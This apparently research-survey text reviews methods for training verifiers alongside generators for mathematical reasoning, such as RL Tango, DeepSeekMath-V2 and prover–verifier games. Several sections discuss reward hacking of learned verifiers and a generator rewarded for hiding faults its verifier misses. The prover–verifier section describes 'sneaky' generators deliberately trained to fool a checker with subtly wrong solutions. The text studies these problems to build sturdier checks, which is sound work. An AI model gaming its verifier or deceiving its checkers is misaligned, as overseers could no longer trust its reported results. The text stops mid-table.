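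Class imbalance was a more serious problem. Most of the generator's early solutions were wrong, so a verifier that always answered "incorrect" would usually be right. Under plain GRPO, the verifier quickly collapsed to that answer. Such a collapse is hard to reverse with GRPO. If all five verdicts on a correct solution are "incorrect", they earn the same reward apart from differences in formatting, and the verifier learns nothing from the examples that could correct it.

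To prevent this, Zha and colleagues multiplied the verifier's advantages by a factor inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions in each class. With 900 wrong solutions and 100 correct ones, the factor is three times as large for the correct ones. This reduces the total weight of the wrong solutions from nine times that of the correct ones to three times. A running average lets the factors change as the generator improves.

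In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) saw the opposite collapse. They trained a judge by reinforcement learning on individually labelled steps, most of which were correct, and it became biased towards accepting everything. They fixed this by discarding examples from the larger class until the two classes were equal in size. Even in a set-up where only 56.5% of the examples were positive, training without balancing reduced the judge's score on a test of step-level verification from 60.5 to 47.9.

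The last safeguard was to reduce the verifier's influence over time. Under GRPO, α decayed exponentially from 0.1 to 0.001. If the decay was spread over all 200 generator steps, α was 0.01 at step 100. Zha and colleagues wanted step rewards to guide early exploration, and reduced α later because they expected the risk of reward hacking to grow.

### Results for the generator

RL Tango compares Tango with training on the answer key alone, using three algorithms that compute advantages differently: GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++. With REINFORCE++, α began at 0.5. The scores are average accuracies on five mathematics tests and on four tests of other kinds of reasoning, such as logic and reading tables.

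| Algorithm | Mathematics, key alone | Mathematics, Tango | Other reasoning, key alone | Other reasoning, Tango |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.0% | 46.1% | 57.6% | 61.1% |
| RLOO | 37.2% | 46.7% | 57.4% | 61.8% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.1% | 46.9% | 57.0% | 61.6% |

The average weights small and large tests equally. Tango raised accuracy under GRPO from 10% to 20% on AIME 2025, or three more of its 30 problems. It also solved two more problems on AIME 2024 and six more of the 40 on AMC 2023. These 11 problems account for about 6.3 of the 9.1 points gained, and each model gave only one answer per problem. The larger tests are better evidence. Tango solved 34 more of the 500 problems on MATH-500, and accuracy on OlympiadBench rose from 36.9% to 43.9%. Similar gains under three algorithms also make chance an unlikely explanation.

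Tango matched GRPO's 200-step accuracy on MATH-500 after 60 generator steps, which Zha and colleagues describe as a 3.3-fold improvement in efficiency. But Tango also needed about 20 verifier updates and the 40 warm-up steps, and its verifier wrote an analysis of every solution at every generator step. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra computation.

*V₁* (2026) controls for this more carefully on coding problems. Each method produced eight outputs per problem. The baseline used all eight for solutions, while the jointly trained models used four for solutions and four for verification. Joint training still did better, even when the baseline ran for longer with fewer outputs per problem. This supports the general idea of training on both tasks, though *V₁* uses a different method from Tango.

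### Whether the verifier learned to judge steps

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, or recognise that every step is sound. Its score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and sound solutions, so a verifier that always gave the same answer would score zero. Tango's verifier averaged 43.9 over the four parts of the test. An instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model, without Tango's training, scored 32.6, and the best comparable process-level verifier, from Skywork, scored 42.1. Skywork's verifier did better on the two easier parts, but Tango's did much better on the two harder ones.

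The judge that Xiong and colleagues trained, also from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, scored 61.9. They labelled the steps by completing each partial solution 16 times, which took about two weeks on eight A100 GPUs. They conclude that a verifier learns far more from direct step labels than from outcome labels. But the two verifiers also differed in their starting checkpoints and training problems, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels.

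A later experiment shows that, with a stronger base model, a verifier can learn to judge steps from outcome labels alone, without a generator being trained alongside it. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained verifiers on 3,200 solutions and, as in Tango, rewarded only the final verdict. One Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters improved from 63.8 to 77.7 on ProcessBench, and a version trained for long reasoning improved from 60.3 to 85.2.

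The written analysis was essential. When Fan and colleagues had the first model output only labels, its score started at 47.5 and rose by just 0.7 points. They explain the benefit of reasoning with an inequality:

information about the steps ≥ H(D | R) − H(error) − H(D | steps, R)

The left-hand side is the information that the verifier's written reasoning adds about which steps are correct. D is the true outcome, R is what the model has encoded before it starts writing, and H measures uncertainty. The reasoning must contain information about the steps if the outcome is hard to guess at the start, the final verdicts are accurate, and the correctness of the steps nearly determines the outcome. But reasoning that consisted only of a correct verdict would also satisfy the inequality, because if we know that a solution is wrong, we know that some step failed, though not which one.

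This gap between verdicts and step labels also appeared in experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where verdict accuracy rose quickly while the ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues suspect that weaker models find a shortcut to the verdict, and they suggest stopping when verdict accuracy levels off and the responses start to shorten.

Their finding matters for Tango because its verifier came from the same Qwen2.5-7B family. On mathematics, Zha and colleagues tracked only the accuracy of final verdicts during training, because their problems had no step labels. They report ProcessBench results only for the finished verifier, so the quality of the verifier's step labels could have peaked earlier without their noticing.

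### Freezing one side

Zha and colleagues observed the step labels during training on a puzzle in which every step has a known answer. The generator receives a list of words and must join their last letters, adding one letter at each step. Training lists had 2 to 10 words, and test lists had up to 12. The generator and verifier were both 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models that had first been trained briefly on lists of 2 to 4 words, mainly to learn the format.

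When both models trained together, the generator reached the highest accuracy of any run, and the verifier kept improving at judging reasoning steps and final answers. When the generator was frozen, the verifier improved at first and then levelled off. When the verifier was frozen, the generator made no progress for about 20 training steps. It improved once α had fallen and the answer key dominated the training signal, but it finished below a generator trained without a verifier.

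This result is good evidence that a bad verifier can be worse than none, but weaker evidence about drift. Harm from drift should grow as the generator moves away from its starting point, but here the harm came at the beginning, and the frozen verifier's accuracy shifted only slightly as the generator changed. The verifier was inaccurate from the start because it had barely been trained.

A better test of co-training would be to freeze an accurate verifier, such as the one from the end of the joint run, and use it to train a new generator. Wu and Raghunathan trained a generator with a frozen verifier and it improved, but the verifier's comments never counted towards the generator's reward.

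### Whether sampled verdicts resist hacking

PRIME's reward model always gives the same score to the same response. Tango's verifier samples its analysis and labels, so the same step may pass once and fail the next time. Zha and colleagues argue that this randomness makes the reward harder to hack.

The argument is weak because reinforcement learning responds to the average reward over many samples. Suppose the verifier accepts one kind of flawed step 90% of the time and an honest attempt at the same step 60% of the time. The average rewards are 0.8/K and 0.2/K, so training favours the flawed step. Sampling might even make an exploit easier to find. If the verifier always gave its more probable label, raising a flawed step's chance of acceptance from 20% to 40% would not change the generator's reward. With sampled labels, the flawed step would pass twice as often.

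However, random errors in the verdicts may do little harm. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports that degraded verifiers harmed GRPO training much less than selection among finished answers, in tests of a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. The proposed explanation is that GRPO standardises rewards and its optimiser, Adam, adjusts for the size of the updates, so a weaker signal can still move the model in the right direction. But if sampling had weakened the signal from an exploit, the same rescaling would restore it.

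Zha and colleagues do not compare sampled labels with deterministic ones from the same verifier. They found that Tango averaged 49.5% on the mathematics tests after 300 steps, against 44.8% for PRIME, with the same data and the same base model for the generator. The two methods differ in the verifier's base model, its training and its use of written reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of sampling. Huang and colleagues advise against verifiers that write out their reasoning, but they tested only frozen ones, so their advice may not apply to a verifier that trains alongside the generator.

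### How much the generator relied on the verifier

Under GRPO, the answer-key advantage always had a weight of at least 0.9. The verifier had almost no influence by the end of training, whereas Cooper's policy depended on its reward model throughout. The Tango results therefore do not show that a co-trained verifier can guide a generator by itself. Zha and colleagues reduced α because they expected the verifier to become a target for hacking, and they report no run in which α stayed high.

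The verifier was the generator's only source of guidance only when all five responses to a problem were wrong. The answer-key advantage is then zero, so only the step labels distinguish the responses. This would happen 59% of the time on a problem that the generator solves in 10% of attempts. Such groups may explain part of Tango's early lead over training on the answer key alone, but the generator learns less from them as α falls.

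*VeriGate* (2026) restricts step rewards to these groups. If some responses are right and others wrong, it uses the ordinary GRPO advantage and ignores the step scores, so they cannot override the answer key. If all are wrong, it gives the step scores full weight at any stage of training. But *VeriGate* takes these scores from existing process-level verifiers, so the generator learns from them alone on the hardest problems, where a verifier's mistakes are most likely to go uncorrected. Combining this rule with Tango's continuing verifier updates would test whether co-training helps when the answer key doesn't distinguish between responses. *CoVerRL* (2026) trains both the generator and verifier roles without an answer key.

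## DeepSeekMath-V2: verifying proofs without an answer key

PRIME, Cooper and Tango all train on problems whose results a program can check. Many proof problems, such as showing that an inequality always holds, have no final answer to compare with a key, so a verifier has to check the steps. Even when there is a final answer, a model can reach it by invalid reasoning, and models trained only on final answers often accept proofs with obvious gaps. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to find faults in proofs without a reference solution, then used it as the reward model for a proof generator. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released the system in November 2025.

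Proof assistants such as Lean check proofs more reliably because they verify every step mechanically. But they accept only proofs written in a formal language, which take a lot of work to produce. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites one formal system that needs hundreds of model calls and millions of tokens to solve a single problem from the Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition. A learned verifier can read proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, but it can make mistakes.

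### A reward for matching the expert's score

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems from the website Art of Problem Solving. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematicians scored a random sample of the proofs. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or serious gap. Shao and colleagues do not report how many proofs the mathematicians scored.

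The verifier writes an analysis of a proof, listing any faults, and ends with a score s′. If the expert's score is s, the verifier's reward is

r = format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where the format factor is 1 if the analysis follows the required layout and 0 otherwise.

This reward favours middling scores when the verifier is unsure. Suppose the verifier thinks a proof has a 40% chance of deserving 0, a 20% chance of deserving 0.5 and a 40% chance of deserving 1. A score of 0.5 earns 0.6 on average, while a score of 0 or 1 earns only 0.5. *V₁* describes a verifier that learned to give every solution about 0.5, until the developers stopped rewarding scores that were more than 0.2 away from the correct one. Shao and colleagues do not report this problem with their verifier.

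A more serious flaw, also present in Tango, is that the reward does not depend on whether the verifier's analysis is right. Suppose a proof fails because step 6 divides by a quantity that could be zero. If the verifier wrongly objects to a valid inequality in step 3 and gives the proof 0, it earns the full reward. A generator that acted on this objection would rewrite a sound step and leave the error in step 6.

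Such mistakes are common even in strong models. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on 888 model-written proofs that experts had analysed in full. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. When its explanation also had to agree with the experts' analysis, the figure fell to 55.1%. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with a wrong or incomplete explanation.

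### Checking the reported faults

To close this gap, Shao and colleagues had experts grade the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. The meta-verifier reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, and checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. It gives 0 if every reported fault is spurious and 0.5 if only some are. The verifier's reward then becomes

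r = format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × meta-verifier's grade

and the invented objection to step 3 earns nothing. Further training on both sets of expert grades produced a single model that could verify proofs and also check analyses.

On held-out proofs, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy in predicting the experts' scores stayed the same. The analyses seem to have improved, but the meta-verifier that graded them had also supplied the training reward, so some of the increase may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier grades highly. Expert grades for the later analyses would have been better evidence.

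Kong and colleagues tested the same idea with a different model. They trained one verifier with a reward for correct verdicts and another with a reward that also covered the explanation. The second rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for the first, and accepted slightly more of the valid ones. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference is at most four or five proofs. Their meta-verifier's task was also easier than that of DeepSeek's, because it could compare each explanation with an expert's analysis.

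Without an expert's analysis, meta-verification depends on the assumption that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for this in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They had one open model, gpt-oss-120b, judge whole research-level proofs and, separately, confirm or dismiss individual proposed errors. They then measured how well the model's scores separated correct proofs from flawed ones and real errors from false ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.68 for whole proofs and 0.90 for proposed errors.

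The meta-verifier does not look for faults that the verifier missed. It is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof contains obvious errors. This does little harm while experts supply the scores, because a verifier that gives 1 to a proof the expert scored 0 receives no reward, but it becomes a problem once expert scores are no longer available.

### One full iteration

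Shao and colleagues train the verifier and generator in turns, using GRPO for both.

1. They train the verifier on the scored proofs and graded analyses.
2. They start the generator from the verifier's checkpoint and train it to write proofs that the verifier scores highly.
3. The improved generator writes new proofs, some with faults that the verifier misses in a single reading. These proofs, once labelled, become training data for the verifier.
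4. They merge the two abilities by rejection sampling, the method Meta used for most versions of Llama 2-Chat. The next verifier starts from the merged checkpoint.

PRIME and Cooper update the reward model at every training step. DeepSeekMath-V2 updates its verifier only between iterations, so the generator in effect trains against a frozen verifier during step 2. Shao and colleagues do not report whether the verifier's scores drifted from expert judgement during this step.

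The generator also has to assess its own work. When Shao and colleagues asked an early version to write a proof and evaluate it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found faults. They therefore had the generator write a self-analysis after each proof and rewarded both parts:

R = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score)

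The proof score comes from the verifier. The self-assessment score is the agreement between the generator's own score and the verifier's, calculated as before, multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade for the self-analysis.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives 1, reports no faults | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | Gives 0.5, reports real faults | 0.62 |
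| 0.5 | Gives 1, reports no faults | 0.50 |
| 0 | Gives 0, reports real faults | 0.24 |
| 0 | Gives 0, invents faults | 0 |
| 0 | Gives 1, reports no faults | 0 |

When the verifier detects a fault, the generator always earns a higher reward for admitting it than for hiding it, and a still higher reward for fixing it. But the formula measures honesty by agreement with the verifier. If the verifier misses a fatal fault and gives the proof 1, a generator that reports the fault and scores its proof 0 receives a reward of 0.76, while one that rates the proof correct receives 1.00.

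### Labelling proofs by repeated checking

Step 3 needs labels for proofs whose faults are hard to see. Mathematicians first provided these labels with the help of several of the verifier's analyses. Shao and colleagues later automated the work. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes m assessments, and the analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings. If at least k of the analyses that gave the lowest score are valid, the proof receives that score as its label. If no analysis reports a confirmed fault, the label is 1. Otherwise, the developers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

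Shao and colleagues do not give the values of n, m and k they used. The example below shows how the rule would work with n = 5, m = 3 and k = 2.

| Scores from five analyses | Assessments confirming each reported fault | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3 of 3 and 2 of 3 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 of 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3 of 3 | None |
| 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 3 of 3 for each 0.5, none for the 0 | None |

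In the first row, two analyses outweigh three that found nothing. A majority vote would work badly here, because when only one in five analyses finds a fault, the others would almost always outvote it. Huang, Tang and colleagues found that majority voting barely improved verification as they added more checks, while rejecting a proof as soon as any check found a fault improved it steadily. In the last row, the rule considers only the lowest score, so the proof gets no label even though two analyses found real minor faults.

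Repeated checking also produces more false alarms. If the verifier wrongly reports a fatal fault in 5% of its analyses of sound proofs, 96% of sound proofs would receive at least one false report over 64 analyses. If the meta-verifier dismisses 90% of these reports, 27% of sound proofs would still have at least one confirmed fault. Setting k = 1 would label all of those proofs 0, while k = 2 would mislabel about 4% of sound proofs and leave 23% without a label. Nie and colleagues had the same problem when they rejected any proof that gpt-oss-120b objected to in at least one of 16 readings. On two of their three test sets, this rule could not keep wrongful rejections below 10%.

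A higher k also misses more real faults. If each analysis had a 0.05 probability of finding a real fault and the meta-verifier always confirmed it, the proof would get a low label 96% of the time with k = 1 but 84% of the time with k = 2. Many of the proofs that miss the low label at k = 2 would have one confirmed report and drop out of the data, even though the verifier could learn most from these hard cases.

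In the last two training iterations, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues write that its labels "aligned well with expert judgments" but do not quantify the agreement.

### Why blind spots are the main risk

If one analysis finds a particular fault with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent analyses finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that one analysis finds the fault | Found by 8 analyses | Found by 64 analyses |
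|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83% | over 99.9999% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 96% |
| 0.02 | 15% | 73% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Extra computation therefore helps greatly with faults that the verifier sometimes notices, but not with faults it cannot recognise. An average detection rate can hide this difference. Suppose p is 0.2 for 90% of flawed proofs and zero for the rest, so that a single analysis finds 18% of faults overall. Running 64 analyses would still miss about one fault in ten, whereas it would miss only about three in a million if p were 0.18 for every flawed proof.

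Kong and colleagues' results suggest that real verifiers behave this way. Their trained verifier rejected 77.0% of invalid proofs in a single pass. If its misses were spread evenly over the invalid proofs, fewer than one in 100,000 would survive eight passes, but 15% did. The test was small and some expert labels may have been wrong, but the gap is far too large for chance, so the misses must have been concentrated in particular proofs.

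Missed faults can then become part of the training data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proofs of hard problems are sound, and the verifier consistently misses the faults in 10% of the other 900. The rule would label 190 proofs as correct, and 90 of them would be wrong. Overall agreement with experts could still be 91%, so a general quality check might not reveal the problem. When the next verifier trains on these wrong labels, an analysis gets no reward for reporting the real fault and scoring the proof 0, but full reward for missing it. The generator also receives full marks for the same kind of proof. Because the two models also start each iteration from the same checkpoint, both can end up treating wrong proofs as correct while every internal score improves.

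A verifier might not notice that a valid proof proves the wrong statement. *QED* (2026), which describes a multi-model system for open problems, found that generators sometimes strengthened an assumption or proved only a special case while presenting the result as the original theorem. Every step of such a proof may be correct, so a verifier that focuses on the steps could accept it repeatedly.

Kong and colleagues also looked at the errors that verifiers missed. Faulty reasoning and incomplete or badly structured arguments accounted for 88% of the invalid proofs accepted by GPT-5.5 and 84% of those accepted by a much smaller model. They interpret this as a shared weakness, though such errors may simply have been the most common in the test. It is more telling that GPT-5.5 seldom made structural errors in its own proofs but often overlooked them in other proofs.

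Changing how a verifier searches a proof can uncover faults that repeated readings miss. Huang, Tang and colleagues had verifiers read the whole proof first, then each half, then smaller parts. They used Gemini 3 Pro to write and revise solutions to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and graded the solutions by hand. The solutions scored 17 out of 42 points when verifiers read the whole proof 12 times, and 22 points when they moved from the whole proof to smaller parts, which also used a quarter fewer tokens. This was a single run on six problems.

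Nie and colleagues report a larger effect. Their method, OSVerify, splits a proof into parts and proposes errors in each. A validator then checks every proposed error, much as DeepSeek's meta-verifier does. With gpt-oss-120b and about 128,000 tokens per solution, OSVerify rejected 86.2% of invalid Putnam solutions, while repeated judgements of the whole proof rejected 41.4%. Both methods were allowed to wrongly reject 5% of valid solutions. The researchers set the thresholds on the test data, which inflates both figures, but repeated judgement had already stopped improving after a few dozen readings.

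Using stronger models, OSVerify then reviewed 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI and found a mistake in each that OpenAI's own models had overlooked. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions still held after correction. In another paper, OSVerify found a mistake that human reviewers and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed. These cases are a good reason to use a differently designed checker as well as more samples, although they don't prove that the earlier reviewers could not have found the mistakes.

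*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents another way to look for a verifier's weaknesses. Its TROJAN procedure uses repeated critique and revision to produce convincing but flawed proofs. These can test a verifier on faults that ordinary samples rarely contain, though the model that writes them may overlook the same faults as the verifier.

### Results from the verifier and from experts

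Some of DeepSeekMath-V2's results rely on its own verifier to grade the proofs. On 91 in-house problems at the level of a Chinese high-school competition, it outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category. The final verifier analyzed each proof eight times, and a majority vote decided whether the proof counted as correct. On 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO, the model's scores improved as it revised its proofs up to seven times. The comparison with other companies' models is weak evidence because only DeepSeek's generator was trained to score well with this family of verifiers.

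Expert grading is better evidence. For each problem in the competitions below, the final model first wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses. It then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proof.

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
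| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 118 of 120 |

The IMO and Chinese results reached gold-medal level, and the highest human score on that Putnam was 90. Shao and colleagues report that the model's proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that it usually identified the real faults in its unsuccessful proofs. This is evidence against a large blind spot on competition problems. But even if every proof that passed was correct, 20 successes would be consistent with an error rate of up to 14%. Proofs in research mathematics may also contain kinds of faults that are rare in competition proofs.

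Expert labels can also be wrong. Huang, Tang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that graders had marked correct and GPT-5 had rejected, and judged that GPT-5 had found a critical error in nine and a minor one in nine more. But 18 of 20 such objections from a smaller Qwen model were baseless, so the value of an objection that graders didn't raise depends heavily on which model makes it.

These results cover the whole system, and Shao and colleagues do not separate the contributions of its parts. They report no run in which the verifier stayed frozen after the first iteration, so the benefit of updating it is unknown. They also do not report training a generator without the meta-verifier or the self-assessment reward. The most relevant experiment for blind spots would be for experts to grade a random sample of the proofs that passed every check at each iteration and count how many were wrong.

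Later projects have reused parts of the system without filling these gaps. *ScalePRM* (2025) also uses extra verification in place of ground truth, to train process-level verifiers. *QED-Nano* (2026) trains a small model first on DeepSeekMath-V2's outputs and then by reinforcement learning, with a separate OpenAI model as the judge. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) adopts the cycle of generation, verification and refinement, and independently measures how far automatic grades can differ from human ones. On the harder half of IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, averaging the automatic grades gave DeepSeekMath-V2 73.8, 11.9 points above the human rating. A different scoring rule gave 57.7, 4.2 points below the human rating.

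## Prover–verifier games: training the verifier against a deceptive generator

The verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 can learn to catch a fault only after a generator has written a proof that contains it. An ordinary generator may not write such proofs until training has begun to reward them. Developers can penalise each exploit after it appears, or they can look for exploits in advance. To do this, they train a generator to write wrong solutions that the current verifier accepts, then retrain the verifier on those solutions with correct labels. If the deceptive generator finds the weaknesses that an ordinary generator would have exploited later in training, the verifier is prepared for some of the drift before it happens.

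### Why the verifier should commit first

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, set up this idea as a game between two neural networks. The prover, which plays the generator's part, is powerful but untrusted. The verifier is trusted but too limited to solve the problem alone. Given a yes-or-no question, the prover sends a message, and the verifier uses it to estimate the probability that the answer is "yes". Their losses are

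prover's loss = −log P(verifier answers "yes")

verifier's loss = −log P(verifier answers correctly)

The prover and the verifier therefore have the same goal when the true answer is "yes" and opposite goals when it is "no". A good outcome has both completeness, meaning that some prover can always convince the verifier of a true "yes", and soundness, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false "yes".

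Whether the prover learns to send sound evidence and the verifier learns to require it depends on which player commits first to a strategy, meaning its network weights. Suppose half the true answers are "yes" and the prover commits first. If its messages are informative, the verifier learns to answer "no" with near certainty when "no" is correct, and the prover's loss on those questions grows without limit. If it always sends the same meaningless message, the verifier can only guess, and the prover's loss is ln 2 (about 0.69). A prover that commits first therefore does best by revealing nothing. If the verifier commits first to accepting only sound evidence, meaningless messages don't help the prover, and it can lower its loss only by sending sound evidence when such evidence exists.

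Anil and colleagues analysed eight versions of the game, which fall into four groups.

| Order of commitment | Result in theory |
|---|---|
| Verifier before prover, and before either sees the question | Every equilibrium is complete and sound |
| Both at once, before seeing the question | Some equilibria are good, but in others the verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover before verifier, and before either sees the question | The prover sends uninformative messages |
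| Any order in which the verifier sees the question before committing | The verifier can commit to the right answer and learns no method of checking |

The verifier-first game corresponds to training a policy against a frozen verifier. Ordinary retraining fits the verifier to the current policy's outputs. The game instead asks for the parameters θ that minimise

L(θ, π_θ)

where L is the verifier's expected error and π_θ is the policy that results from training against θ. Finding π_θ for every candidate θ would be far too expensive, so Anil and colleagues updated the two networks in turns and tested the finished verifier afterwards. They froze it and trained the prover further, then used an optimiser to search directly for messages that the verifier would accept.

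In one experiment, each image contained a small blue or red plus sign, and the prover always argued for blue. The verifier could examine only part of the image, so it needed the prover's message to locate the sign. After training in the game, the frozen verifier had a precision of 1.0 against the strengthened prover and 0.99 against directly optimised messages. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover had a precision of zero against both, because a cooperative prover can send the answer itself and the verifier never has to learn to check it.

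These were toy problems, and the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. For the image task, Anil and colleagues report the best checkpoint from the best of four runs, so those figures show that training can produce a robust verifier, but not that it does so reliably.

### Helpful and deceptive solutions to mathematics problems

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to language models from the GPT-4 family, using grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. In the main experiment, the verifier had a thousandth of the generator's pretraining compute. The prompt assigns the generator one of two roles, whereas Tango's generator is always trained to give the right answer. In both roles, the generator is trained to write solutions that the verifier accepts, but they should be correct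 in the helpful role and wrong in the deceptive role, which the paper calls "sneaky".

Each round has three steps.

1. Train a verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem, using the Bradley–Terry loss. Its data mixes solutions from the original generator with solutions from every earlier round, and each source supplies equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.
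2. Freeze the verifier and train the generator against it with PPO, assigning the two roles equally often.
3. Add solutions from the trained generator to the mixture for the next round.

Both models return to their original weights at the start of each round, so only the verifier's data changes. The total amount of that data stays constant, and the two models train on separate halves of the problems.

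The generator's reward depends on v, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that problem and role.

| Solution | v above zero | v zero or below |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the role (helpful and correct, or deceptive and wrong) | +v | −1 |
| Does not fit the role | −v | −1 |

Even a correct solution in the helpful role receives −1 if its score is no better than average, so the reward prioritises persuasion over correctness. Kirchner and colleagues also tried the reverse priority, giving the verifier's score to any solution that fitted its role and −2 to any other. That version worked worse, probably because the two roles quickly developed different styles. The verifier could then predict correctness by recognising the role, without checking the mathematics. Under this alternative reward, a very small classifier could tell the roles apart throughout training. Under the main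 reward, it could do so by the end of the first round but did little better than guessing in the last.

To measure robustness, Kirchner and colleagues froze the verifiers from five rounds and trained new generators to attack each one, using three different rewards. The attacks took more training steps to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the generator's compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers from after the initial round. When it had a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4. Later verifiers were also better at picking a correct solution from pools in which half the solutions were wrong.

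The deceptive solutions also became subtler. Early ones often contained several obvious mistakes or rambled about irrelevant details. A later one answers a problem in which two flatmates split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet, and each gallon covers 400. Its only error is giving 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which leads to four gallons instead of three and a cost of $100 per flatmate instead of $75.

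Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version without roles, which rewarded the generator only for the verifier's score. They ran each round until fewer than 20% of the generator's solutions were correct, then added labelled solutions from the whole run to the verifier's data. The generator generally took longer to exploit later verifiers in this version too, though their resistance to the other attacks improved only in some cases. Ordinary reward hacking can therefore produce useful training examples, as long as they are labelled using an answer key. The experiments do not establish how much robustness the deceptive role adds.

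### The trade-off between correctness and ease of checking

Kirchner and colleagues wanted both verifiers that were hard to fool and solutions that people could check. For comparison, they trained a generator using only the answer key. It became the most accurate generator, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Eventually they became largely unintelligible.

The researchers then asked 75 contractors to judge solutions within 45 seconds each, without notes or a calculator. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, they had about 16,000 judgements. When the generator was trained only on correctness, the contractors became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions as training continued. With the game's helpful solutions, they became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the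 original model's, and the generator solved far more problems than that model. But it solved fewer than the generator trained only on correctness, a gap that the paper calls a "legibility tax".

The accuracy lost by making solutions easy to check may be smaller than it appears. The generator used the same text to work out its answer and to explain it, so making that text easy to check may have restricted how the generator could reason. Kirchner and colleagues suggest training one model to find answers and another to turn its working into a readable argument. The gap would also have been smaller if they had stopped the comparison run earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but easier to read.

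The abstract also reports that people became worse at judging deceptive solutions in later rounds. This evidence is much weaker because it comes from a pilot with ten contractors who saw the rounds in order over a month, so learning or fatigue could have changed their accuracy. The main study is reasonable evidence that training against a small verifier can make honest solutions easier for people to check, but it doesn't show whether the same errors fool both the verifier and people.

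### A critic that looks for the weakest point

Checking a longer output can require many separate tests. A biography may contain 30 factual claims, and no finite set of tests covers everything a program might do. *RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic; Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to choose what to check. Here the generator is always trained to produce correct outputs, and the critic is its opponent.

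Let R(s, a, c) be 1 if output a to prompt s satisfies criterion c, and 0 otherwise. An output is fully correct only if its lowest R over all criteria is 1. The critic learns to find a criterion that gives this minimum, which makes the objective

max over generators, min over critics, of the average R(s, a, c)

For each prompt, the generator writes several outputs and the critic proposes one or more likely failures in each. An external validator checks the proposals. DPO then trains the generator to prefer outputs that had no confirmed failures over outputs that failed, and the critic to prefer proposals that identified a real failure.

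For biographies, the critic names a sentence and a false claim in it. The validator confirms that the sentence makes the claim, so that the critic can't invent one. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia. For code, the critic proposes a test input. The validator runs the generator's program and a reference solution on that input and compares the results.

Wu and colleagues scored biographies by FactScore, the share of factual claims that Wikipedia supports. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 generator writing eight sentences, RLAC scored 0.889. FactTune-FS, which checks every claim, scored 0.867, and training against a fixed reward model called ArmoRM scored 0.723. RLAC made 76,800 calls to the validator, while FactTune-FS made 438,949, or 5.7 times as many. For four-sentence biographies the ratio was 4.4, so RLAC's relative saving grew with length. These counts exclude the compute used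 to run and train the critic.

The coding experiments used 2,000 problems, about 9% of the data available to the two main baselines. AceCoder-Rule rewards programs for passing a supplied set of tests, and AceCoder-RM uses a fixed reward model. Each score below is an average of nine benchmark results.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.8 | 55.1 |
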